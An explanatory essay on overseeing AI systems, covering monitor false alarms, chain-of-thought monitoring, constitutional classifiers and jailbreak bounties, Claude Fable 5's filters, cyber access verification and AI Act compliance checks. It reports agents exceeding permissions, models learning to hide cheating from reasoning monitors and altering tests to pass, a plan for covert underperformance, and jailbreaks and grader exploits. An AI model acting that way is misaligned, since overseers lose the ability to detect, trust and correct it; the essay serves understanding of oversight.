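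The classifier has two stages. The first is quick and is instructed to block when in doubt. It misses 6.6% of overeager actions and blocks 8.5% of ordinary ones. A slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first blocked, which cuts false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. In a session with 200 harmless commands, the second stage reduces wrongly blocked commands from 17 to about one. Anthropic accepted the extra misses because it designed auto mode largely for people who would otherwise turn the checks off.

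### A hundred harmful sessions in ten million

False alarms are a bigger problem when harm is rare. Suppose a company's monitor reads 10 million sessions a day, and 1 in 100,000 is harmful, which makes 100 harmful sessions. The monitor detects 99% of them and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the others:

Real alarms: 100 × 0.99 = 99

False alarms: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

About 10,100 alarms arrive each day, and only about 1 in 100 is real. The monitor is very accurate, but it checks so many harmless sessions that even a tiny error rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. Reviewing all the alarms at five minutes each takes about 840 hours a day, the full-time work of 105 people.

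If the company has only 20 reviewers, who each read alarms for six hours a day, they have time for 1,440. If they pick alarms at random, they will read about 14 of the 99 real ones. If they try to read everything, they will have 43 seconds for each alarm. The company will probably raise the threshold until only about 1,440 alarms arrive, so its staffing will determine which sessions count as suspicious enough to review.

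How many harmful sessions a higher threshold misses depends on how the scores are distributed. If the scores of harmless and harmful sessions follow two bell curves of equal width, the monitor would still catch about 96 of the 100 harmful sessions. But real scores may not follow this pattern. Some harmful sessions look almost exactly like ordinary work. They score only slightly above the old threshold, if at all, so raising it removes them from the queue first.

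Reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose the company hires enough people to read all 10,100 alarms properly, and they recognize 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly uphold 1% of the false alarms. They will act against 89 harmful sessions and 100 harmless ones, so more than half of the users they penalize will have done nothing wrong. A company that suspends accounts on this basis needs a way for users to appeal, which takes up more of its reviewers' time.

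A company can also slow down the work that needs watching. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that in 2026 Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, partly to set up real-time monitoring. Most training had resumed by September, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitors.

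### Reasoning written by the model under watch

Many AI models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why this reasoning could reveal more than the actions do. Training rewards the model for its final answer and generally doesn't judge the reasoning directly, so the reasoning may contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave.

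In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI describe testing an AI monitor while training one of the company's most advanced models. The model had to write code that passed a set of tests, and it found two tricks for skipping them. The monitor, a weaker model called GPT-4o, caught 60% of the uses of these tricks when it read only the model's actions, and 95% when it also read the reasoning. About 23% of its alarms matched neither trick, though some of those may have been for other kinds of cheating.

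However, the party under suspicion writes this evidence. It is as if the farmer in the crop-insurance example kept the rain gauge's logbook. He might keep it honestly until his insurance payment depended on it.

Baker and colleagues examined what happens when an agent's reward depends on its reasoning. They trained a less advanced agent to pass tests without setting off a monitor that read its chain of thought. Early in training, the agent solved more tasks honestly than an agent trained in the usual way, and it cheated no more. With further training, it learned to cheat without writing about it. It still cheated less than the ordinary agent, but the monitor caught almost none of its cheating. In one case, the agent's chain of thought covered sensible ways to fix the code, but the agent then changed a test to make it pass instead.

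The monitor in this experiment couldn't read the agent's actions, which made cheating easier to hide. It may also be hard for models to cheat in more complicated ways without reasoning about it openly, although the researchers expect more capable models to get better at doing so.

Google accidentally got a similar result in a small training run that wasn't part of any production model, according to a passage from its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). A penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61%. But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer had access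 to the reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts about as much at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the silent ones increased from about 11 to 46. Anyone tracking only the model's vocabulary would have concluded that it was cheating much less.

Developers may not know that they have put pressure on a model's reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training reward in about 8% of episodes. The same error had affected two earlier models before Anthropic noticed it, and a separate, much smaller error had affected one of those two. Redwood argues that reading 100 random samples of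 what the reward system received would probably have exposed the larger problem. If an error affects 8% of episodes, the chance that it appears in none of the 100 samples is about 0.02%. But the smaller error affected fewer than 1 in 10,000 episodes, so the same check would almost certainly have missed it.

Redwood suspects that Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, but doesn't think these accidents are the main cause. It also notes that Anthropic's safety case did not rely heavily on reading the models' reasoning.

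A monitor that reads a model's reasoning depends on how developers trained the model, which the transcript doesn't record. A transcript with no mention of cheating looks the same whether the model behaved honestly or cheated and had learned not to mention it. To tell the difference, someone has to compare the reasoning with the model's actions or inspect the training process.

A model's design can also make its written reasoning a less faithful guide to what it is doing. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* discusses a September 2026 report by The Information that OpenAI is using one such design, a technique called recurrent depth. According to the report, OpenAI had not observed this problem in the model concerned.

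### How well people check an agent's work

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are safe and a perfect reviewer would approve those too, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users do reject 39% of the agent's plans, though perhaps because they want a different plan and not because they see a danger.

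Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study to find out whether people notice dangerous requests. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused six that auto mode had allowed. They also refused less often as requests accumulated, from about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

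Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own code, or more careful because they knew someone was evaluating them. The gap is so large that these details are unlikely to explain all of it.

Another experiment helps explain why people miss so much. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 participants complete programming tasks with an AI agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed visibly, and sometimes it contained a defect that the available checks didn't reveal. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, while remaining highly confident. Many did check the code, but they ran general checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, or found evidence of it and misread it.

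Automation bias is people's tendency to defer to an automated system instead of looking for independent evidence. It tends to grow when the system is usually right. One of twelve people whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before the experiment said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." The researchers also cite an older observation by Bainbridge, who called it an irony of automation that people must step in when a machine fails, even though relying on it has left them without the practice they need.

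None of these participants was a professional alarm reviewer. An alarm reviewer is warned that each session may be harmful, and this warning is much like the visible failures that people noticed easily. But most of the warnings are false. At five minutes per alarm and six hours of reading a day, a reviewer in the earlier example reads 72 alarms a day and gets a real one about every day and a half. The drop from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers suggests that such repetitive work could make a reviewer less alert, though it doesn't show by how much.

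### How closely model judges match experts

A company that is short of reviewers can have another model read the queue. To decide whether to trust that model, developers usually compare its judgments with those of experts. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas. For *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared pairs of AI-written research reports. *PRBench* (2025) asked pairs of experts to grade AI answers to professional questions against detailed criteria. All three found that a good model agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another:

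| Study | Measure | Model and expert | Two experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *InsightPro* | Correlation | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| *The Alien Space of Science* | Same choice | 68% | 58% |
| *PRBench*, best model | Cohen's kappa | 0.61 | 0.59 |

These comparisons set a low standard because the experts often disagreed. The 68% comes from 50 judgments of 10 pairs of reports, with a margin of error from 54% to 80%. In *InsightPro*, the model matched the experts' level of agreement on every quality except soundness, the one they agreed on least. This exception is worrying because soundness is the quality closest to whether an idea is right.

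Results are worse in some fields. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) tested several open models as judges of explanations of court decisions. At best, they reached what statisticians call "fair" agreement with a legal expert, and even that result is uncertain because the test used only 30 documents.

Cohen's kappa, the measure in the table's last row, corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

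κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is how often two judges agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. The correction matters a lot for rare events. If 1 alarm in 100 is real, a model that dismisses every alarm agrees with a perfect expert 99% of the time. But chance would also produce 99% agreement, so the model's kappa is zero.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 model judges in about 541,000 judgments. On a widely used set of comparisons between chatbot answers, a judge that agreed with people 85% of the time had a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of only about 0.48. Ties probably explain part of that gap, because the 85% excludes comparisons that people called a draw. The best judges did much better on questions with correct answers. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, matched the answer key 96% of the time, with a kappa of 0.88. A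 model judge may therefore be quite good at determining whether a program works but less good at predicting which of two answers people will prefer.

Norman and colleagues also found that a judge can be consistent without being accurate. Two of the models nearly always gave the same verdict when they judged the same pair of answers again, yet they strongly favored answers in one position, whatever the answers contained. Repeating a test therefore reveals random errors but not a steady bias.

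People or AI systems that learn a model judge's weaknesses can also fool it.

### What nobody would otherwise read

The best argument for monitors is that people can't read everything. In the example with 10 million daily sessions, reading each one for five minutes would take more than 830,000 hours a day. Reading only the sessions the monitor flags would take 840. If reviewers spent those 840 hours on randomly chosen sessions, they would find about one harmful session every ten days. By reading the flagged sessions instead, they could find 99 a day. A monitor can therefore be very useful even though nearly all its alarms are false.

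Anthropic describes three incidents inside the company in which auto mode's classifier blocked an agent's actions without needing a person to be watching. In one, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, an agent tried to shut down processes across about two thousand groups of running programs and to delete resources that hundreds of processors were using to train models. A third agent had instructions to set up read-only access to billing records but chose a role with full administrative control.

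Data from ordinary use also favors the monitor. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is less clear because a model graded the harm and people may choose auto mode for different kinds of work.

OpenAI monitors its own employees' coding agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that over five months the system read tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alarms, many of them from deliberate tests. That is about seven a day, few enough for people to investigate carefully. The monitor caught every incident employees had reported separately, as well as others they might have missed.

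This is good evidence that the monitor catches what an attentive employee would catch. It is weaker evidence about misbehavior that employees wouldn't notice, because they can't report it. No real session triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for problems such as coherent scheming. OpenAI can't tell from the absence of alarms whether no agent schemed or the monitor missed one that did.

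## Constitutional classifiers and access checks

A monitor usually raises an alarm and leaves the decision to whoever reads it. A constitutional classifier has to block or allow an answer on its own, while the answer is still appearing on the user's screen, because blocking a dangerous answer after someone has read it does little good. People therefore make their judgments in advance, when they write the rules, set the threshold and decide what would count as a failure.

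### From written rules to a filter

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built the first version at Anthropic and describe it in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a field such as chemical weapons. They worried less about a single leaked answer, because making a weapon takes many steps and an untrained person would need reliable help with most of them.

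The work starts with a constitution, which here means two lists in ordinary language, one of permitted content (such as high-school chemistry or facts about common medicines) and one of forbidden content (such as ways to obtain restricted chemicals). *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's summary of the research, gives the example of rules that permit recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

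A language model that was not trained to refuse requests then writes questions and answers for every category on both lists. Another model removes any refusals. Software produces more examples by translating and rewording the existing ones and by imitating known jailbreaks, and a third model invents new attacks. The researchers also add harmless material from contractors so that the filter learns what ordinary use looks like.

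The researchers train two classifiers on this collection, one for what the user writes and one for what the model answers. The second scores the answer after every token (a word or part of a word), estimating whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the software stops the answer. Later in training, the researchers count the highest score so far instead of the latest one. This matches how the filter works in use, since a harmless ending can't undo a decision to stop.

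For an improved version of the filter, the researchers tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on refusals. The filter could refuse at most an extra 0.5% of multi-turn conversations from a public collection, and at most 5% of single questions from the same source. A similar 5% limit applied to a standard test of excessive refusals. Experiments can measure how many attacks get through at each setting, but they can't determine whether refusing an extra 0.5% of conversations is acceptable.

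Each synthetic example gets its label from the category that produced it, so nobody has to label examples one by one. This is efficient, but a mistake in the constitution can do more damage than one annotator's slip in RLHF, which has little effect on the reward model. If a constitution puts a topic on the wrong list, a model may write thousands of examples with the wrong label, and the classifier will learn the mistake as thoroughly as everything else. Automation applies at scale the constitution writers' judgment of what is dangerous, and can extend it to cases they never considered, but it has no independent way of checking that judgment.

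### The 2026 redesign

The original classifiers read questions and answers separately, but some answers are recognizably harmful only when read with the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier that reads the answer together with everything before it. In tests with human attackers, serious failures per attempt fell by about half, but the new classifier needed 50% more computing power.

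To reduce compute, the researchers added a lightweight first stage that checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier, much like the two stages in Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this to escalating a request to a manager, although the exchange goes to another model rather than a person.

The final version uses a linear probe as its first stage. A language model computes thousands of internal numbers for every token it writes. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for harmful content. The model computes those numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. During training, the researchers averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word wouldn't get a whole answer flagged.

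When the probe's score is high enough, the second classifier reads the exchange too, and the system combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges for a second check, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Anthropic says the system adds roughly 1% more computation, down from 23.7% for the earlier system.

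Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of the probe and the second classifier were more independent than those of two ordinary classifiers, so combining them caught more attacks. However, their standards aren't independent. In the probe experiments, the training labels came from a larger constitutional classifier, which had learned from a constitution. If the people who wrote the constitution had misjudged a topic, both stages would probably repeat the error.

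### Who decides whether the filter failed

Anthropic tested the first prototype with a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to find flaws. It invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that would make the model answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part. The researchers estimated that they spent 4,720 hours on it, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. The widely quoted "over 3,000 hours" comes from the low end of that range. Nobody found a universal jailbreak.

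That verdict depends on other judgments. To decide whether an answer was harmful enough, the researchers had an unguarded model answer each question several times. A model then turned those answers into a rubric, a list of points that a detailed answer would probably contain. Another model compared each attacker's result with the rubric and counted the matches. A result counted as a success if it scored at least half the unguarded answers' average.

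Such a rubric can misjudge whether an answer works. Suppose an unguarded model's bread recipes average 10 points out of 12, so 5 points count as success. A recipe with flour, water, salt, a kneading time and an oven temperature passes, although the loaf won't rise without yeast. If the cutoff is 10 points instead, a recipe with everything essential can fail because it leaves out three refinements. The rubric also carries over the unguarded model's mistakes. Nobody tested the weapons answers by following them, so the grading measured how closely they resembled another model's answer, not whether the instructions would work.

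The result depends as much on the number of answers required as on their detail. Participants submitted 113 reports, and none answered all ten questions at half the detail of an unguarded model. Nine answered more than six, so a requirement of seven would have produced nine successful jailbreaks instead of none. At full detail, no report answered more than five. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on "the vast majority" of questions, and it isn't obvious that this means ten out of ten.

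They also found that many of the best reports had succeeded more by exploiting the grader's rubric than by getting past the filter, much as a policy in training exploits a reward model. Long answers, for example, earned points through sheer length, and the researchers thought that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores suggested. They concluded that "attackers tend to target a system's weakest component," which in this case was the evaluation.

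One report appeared to contain answers to everything, but the researchers traced it to a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. They didn't count it as a classifier failure, which is reasonable for judging the classifier, but a real attacker would still have received the text.

The prototype's more basic problem was that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, the improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is small enough to be chance. It also cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. But the people in the bounty program spent their thousands of hours testing the prototype, not the version with the low refusal rate.

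In February 2025 Anthropic gave the public a week to try to get past a filter and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The filter held for five days, and then four participants got past it on all eight questions. Anthropic ruled that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another was a borderline case. The other two had obtained detailed answers to every question, but their methods didn't meet the contest's definition of a universal jailbreak. The company that built the filter also decided whether it had failed, and a $20,000 prize depended on that decision. Anthropic paid all four participants, $55,000 in total.

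The automated grader also made mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on one question. Anthropic calculated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome if the grader had run again. Most participants could resubmit, so this probably had very little effect on the contest.

Unlike real attackers, participants had a grader that told them immediately whether an answer was detailed enough. The filter also stayed the same all week, whereas a company can normally update it after an attack. But a determined attacker can spend more than a week and doesn't have to report what they find.

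### What 1,700 hours can establish

The 2026 study used eight questions and called a jailbreak "high-risk" if it answered more than five of them at half detail:

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Answered all eight | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0 at full detail | 0.036% |
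| Final version, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found one high-risk jailbreak. That was the lowest failure rate of the four, but a single failure is weak evidence of improvement. If the final version were no better than the two-stage system before it, and attempts were independent, testers would still have found at most one high-risk jailbreak about 48% of the time. If it were as weak as the earlier design, the chance of such a good result would still be 12%.

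Whether testers find a universal jailbreak also depends partly on who they are, which a total number of hours doesn't show. The bounty program's paid participants made 569,000 attempts without finding one at full detail. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert attackers outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

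The fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% also overstates the improvement, because the two figures measure different things. The 0.38% is an increase over an unguarded model, measured on 5,000 conversations under rules about chemical weapons. The 0.05% is the share of a month's traffic that the new system flagged under different rules. In the 2026 study, an earlier design refused 0.073% of real traffic. On that comparison, the redesign cut refusals by about a third, not the 87% in Anthropic's announcement, though the cost savings were much larger.

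### Claude Fable 5 and its filters

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model, with unusually broad filters. If a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic acknowledged at launch that the filters were "still stricter than would be ideal" and estimated that they affected fewer than 5% of sessions.

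The 5% average meant very little disruption for most people but a great deal for biologists. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the older model, though it got a normal answer soon afterward. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5's score on a graduate-level science test fell from 93% to 56% with the filters on.

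Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains the trade-off. The company believed that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and its classifiers could not yet separate dangerous requests from similar harmless ones. It could have delayed the release by weeks or months to improve the classifiers, but it chose to release the model sooner and block almost all biology requests, including a "safety margin" of requests that were very likely harmless.

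A simple calculation shows why a filter might block requests that are almost certainly innocent. Let p be the chance that a request is harmful, M the cost of answering a harmful one and F the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is better when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

If answering a harmful request is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the filter should block any request with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. If it is only 100 times as bad, the cutoff rises to about 1 in 100. A classifier can help estimate the chance that a request is harmful, but nobody has measured how much worse the first mistake is than the second for biological weapons. Anthropic's managers had to judge that, and a cancer researcher might well have judged it differently.

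In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology constitution with advice from internal and external experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Biology requests then went to a less capable model about 85% less often. If people were still asking the same kinds of questions, the company later considered most of what the launch filter had diverted to be safe enough to allow. The change shows how much depends on the people who write the lists. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design continued to go to the less capable model.

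Another restriction caused a bigger dispute. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, describes a paragraph in the model's 319-page safety document. When Fable 5 detected a request about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them, it would deliberately give a weaker answer without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The company wanted to avoid speeding up rival developers who might have weaker safeguards, and a hidden limit is harder to work around than a visible one.

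Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who builds open AI models, accepted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that Anthropic was entitled to its visible filters, but he called a model that secretly becomes less capable "categorically misaligned AI." Anthropic agreed the day after the launch to make the restriction visible, and a spokesperson told Fortune that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff."

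Besides raising a question of honesty, a hidden restriction makes the filter's mistakes harder to find. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, reports of wrongly blocked requests help the company narrow its filters. A user who gets a weak answer and no notice will probably blame the model or their own question and has no reason to report anything, so secrecy would have deprived Anthropic of one of its main ways to learn about classifier errors.

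Later in June, the U.S. government and Anthropic judged the same jailbreak differently. Researchers at Amazon had reported a way of prompting Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to provide an exploit (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, this led to an export-control directive, which kept the model offline until Anthropic could restore it with a stricter classifier. But the company maintained that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities," meaning abilities that only its strongest class of models has. The filter had clearly let something through, and the disagreement was over whether a jailbreak matters if weaker models can do the same thing.

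### The same words from different people

Even a filter with perfect rules can't always distinguish a harmful request from a legitimate one. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code," which could come from a programmer who wants to repair the code or a thief who has stolen it. The same problem arises in biology. Scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against, and Anthropic notes that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom.

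The request is identical in both cases, like the message "112 millimeters." A filter that reads only the text must treat both senders the same way, so it will either block the programmer or help the thief. More training can't fix this, because the text doesn't contain the fact that distinguishes them. Context helps when people are careless or honest, but someone who wants to mislead the filter can make up the context too, for example by claiming to be a nurse.

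The companies have therefore started collecting information about users from outside the conversation. The filter relaxes its rules when it receives a report that an account has approval, which makes the approval process an oracle in the blockchain sense.

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber program in February 2026. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) states that wider access requires more confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether they have permission. In August the company introduced two levels of access under the name Daybreak. Blue gives users doing defensive work access to general models with many of the filters removed, while Red gives access to models that OpenAI has trained specifically for security testing.

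A user's access level can matter far more than the wording of the request. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test with requests for advanced work such as developing exploits. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for users with Blue access, because the model itself still refused most of them. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95.0%. For these requests, preventing misuse depends almost entirely on approving the right people.

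Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels of access. Defense Access is open to individuals and organizations, who can usually expect a decision in two days. Red Team Access, for organizations that test security by attacking it, allows up to 75 users. Specialized Access covers tests of systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the U.S. government. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a separate program for biologists, which the company was also setting up with the government.

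### What each check proves

Between them, the two cybersecurity programs ask for several kinds of evidence, depending on the applicant and the level:

| Check | What it supports | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Photo ID and live selfie | The applicant looks like the person on an apparently valid document | What the person intends, and who will use the account later |
| Hardware security key | Someone holding a registered key signed in | Whether that person is the approved user |
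| Business registration | A registered organization has this name | Whether it does the work it describes |
| Professional certificate or past test report | Someone has relevant training or experience | Whether they will use it lawfully |
| Declaration of security controls | The organization has made a promise | Whether the controls exist and work |
| Confirmation that tests have permission | Someone has accepted responsibility | Whether the owner of a particular system agreed |

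Applicants' purpose is harder to establish than their identity. They describe their security work in their own words, which is no better proof of their intentions than a prompt would be. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a screenshot usually isn't enough. Anthropic then relies less on the applicant and more on whoever runs the registry, much as the Italian dairy cooperative planned to rely on an outside certifier. A registry can confirm that a tester passed an exam, but not what the tester will do later.

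Some of Anthropic's criteria require predictions that no document could settle. An October version of the *Cyber Verification Program* lists the risks that someone could force an organization to hand over its access and that the organization might pass the capabilities on. The program also applies more caution to organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These judgments may be sensible, but an applicant would find them hard to disprove.

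Identity checks can still deter misuse without revealing anyone's intentions, because a person who has shown a passport has something to lose. The deterrent is much weaker if the identity is fake. *Web fraud enters a new age* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that criminals sell complete synthetic identities for as little as $200, and that these can pass the "know your customer" checks that financial companies use. The report covers online fraud in general, not these programs, whose selfies and other requirements may stop many such identities. But it suggests that an ID check alone is cheap to get past for anyone who could make thousands of dollars from a cyberattack.

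The verification process can also fail without an attacker. OpenAI removed access from some Daybreak Blue accounts after correcting a technical issue in its own process, apologized for the error and asked the users to apply again. The filter could not have detected the problem, because a mistaken approval looks the same as any other.

Identity checks also go out of date. An honest employee can change jobs or develop a grudge, and a thief can take over an approved account. Both companies have responded with stricter sign-in rules. OpenAI requires individual users to have a physical security key, which makes it much harder to steal an account remotely but doesn't stop users from misusing their own accounts.

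Permission is the hardest thing to check, because it depends on someone outside the conversation and usually outside the approved organization. A security tester might attack a bank's computers with the bank's consent, then use the same account and nearly the same prompts to attack a competitor's computers without consent. Anthropic requires company and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. OpenAI makes users responsible for staying within the permission they have, but neither rule gives the filter a way to verify that permission with the systems' owner.

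The companies therefore continue to monitor users after approving them. Anthropic's program normally requires the company to keep users' data so that staff can review automated warnings, and Anthropic can withdraw access at any time. Organizations exempt from data retention can use the program without leaving those records, so more depends on the original decision to approve them.

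## Automated checks of compliance with AI rules

The access programs let AI companies decide which users to trust. Governments and the public have a similar problem with the companies themselves, since most of the evidence about what a company has built is on its own computers. Software can do some of the checking in three ways:

| Check | What it measures | What the rule is meant to control | Who vouches for the link |
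|---|---|---|---|
| A number against a limit | The developer's estimate of the computing used in training | Models capable enough to cause large-scale harm | The legislators who chose computing as a stand-in |
| A document against a requirement | What the provider wrote about its system | How the system works and how people use it | The provider |
| A signed record from a computer | Which device and software produced the record | What the computing was for, and whether the company declared all of it | The chip maker for the device, and inspectors for the rest |

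### Training compute and the EU's limit

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission and accept extra duties, such as testing the model for serious risks. Software can easily check whether the number of operations exceeds the threshold, but the developer has to supply that number.

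One common estimate multiplies the model's parameters by the tokens in its training data, then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the limit. Another method uses the chips' speed and running time. If 5,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, ran at full speed for 58 days, they would perform 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. But chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If they average 35% of full speed, the total is about 8.8 × 10²⁴, which is under the limit. At 45%, it is about 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is over. The logs needed to determine the actual average belong to the developer.

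The developer also has to decide which computing to count. The Act's preamble includes computing used to generate synthetic training data, so a developer who trains on text from an older model must work out how much computing was used to generate that text.

Even an exact total of the computing used to train a model is only a proxy for the danger the model poses. The proxy gets worse over time, because better training methods produce more capable models from the same amount of computing. The EU AI Act allows for this by using its computing limit to start a procedure in which officials can overrule the result in either direction. A developer can argue that a model above the limit poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it or change the limit.

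### Documents and the lawyers who grade them

Most legal requirements are not numerical. For example, the AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers. Assessors rely heavily on the provider's technical documentation, and an assessment can take two and a half days and cost €7,500, according to estimates cited by Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *AIReg-Bench*, tested whether language models could do the work instead.

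Real documentation is mostly confidential, so the researchers had a language model write 120 excerpts about fictional systems, in fields ranging from exam proctoring to emergency dispatch. They steered a third of the excerpts toward compliance and the rest toward violations. Three legal experts from a team of six law students, graduates and lawyers scored each excerpt from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely). The researchers used the median of the three scores as the answer key.

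The best of ten models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the key on 113 of the 120 excerpts. Its weighted kappa, an agreement measure that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.863. The weakest, o3 mini, was more lenient than the key on 54% of the excerpts and stricter on fewer than 2%. When the researchers told another model, GPT-4o, to be harsh and critical, it became less lenient but matched the key less well on every other measure.

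These were 2025 models, and today's would probably score higher. But a higher score means closer agreement with experts who often disagreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.651 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which Marino and colleagues consider too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from one expert who scored harshly and another who scored generously. Leaving both out would have raised agreement to 0.786, but the researchers kept them because choosing experts after seeing their scores would have been worse. For one credit-scoring system, the experts' three scores were 1, 5 and 5, so the answer key uses 5, and a model that agrees with the lawyer who gave a 1 loses marks.

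The lawyers had little guidance because no court had interpreted the Act and the technical standards meant to make its requirements concrete were unfinished. A later ruling could make some answers in the key wrong even if the documents stayed the same.

The test also couldn't check whether a document is true, because the systems described in it don't exist. Suppose a bank writes that a trained employee reviews every rejected loan application, but the employee actually clicks through 400 an hour. A lawyer and a language model could both give the document a 5. Marino and colleagues warn that developers might also tailor their documentation to the model that grades it. A provider with access to the same model could revise the text until it scored well, without changing the lending system.

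### What a chip can sign

Signed records could replace some of the provider's word. Some AI chips, including Nvidia's H100, can already produce attestations, mainly so that cloud customers can confirm that their data is on protected hardware. The check works roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip and certifies the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, it computes a hash of the low-level software it loads. Different software gives a different hash.
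3. An inspector sends the chip a new random number.
4. The chip signs a report that contains the hashes and the random number, so the operator can't reuse an old report.
5. The inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with a list of approved software.

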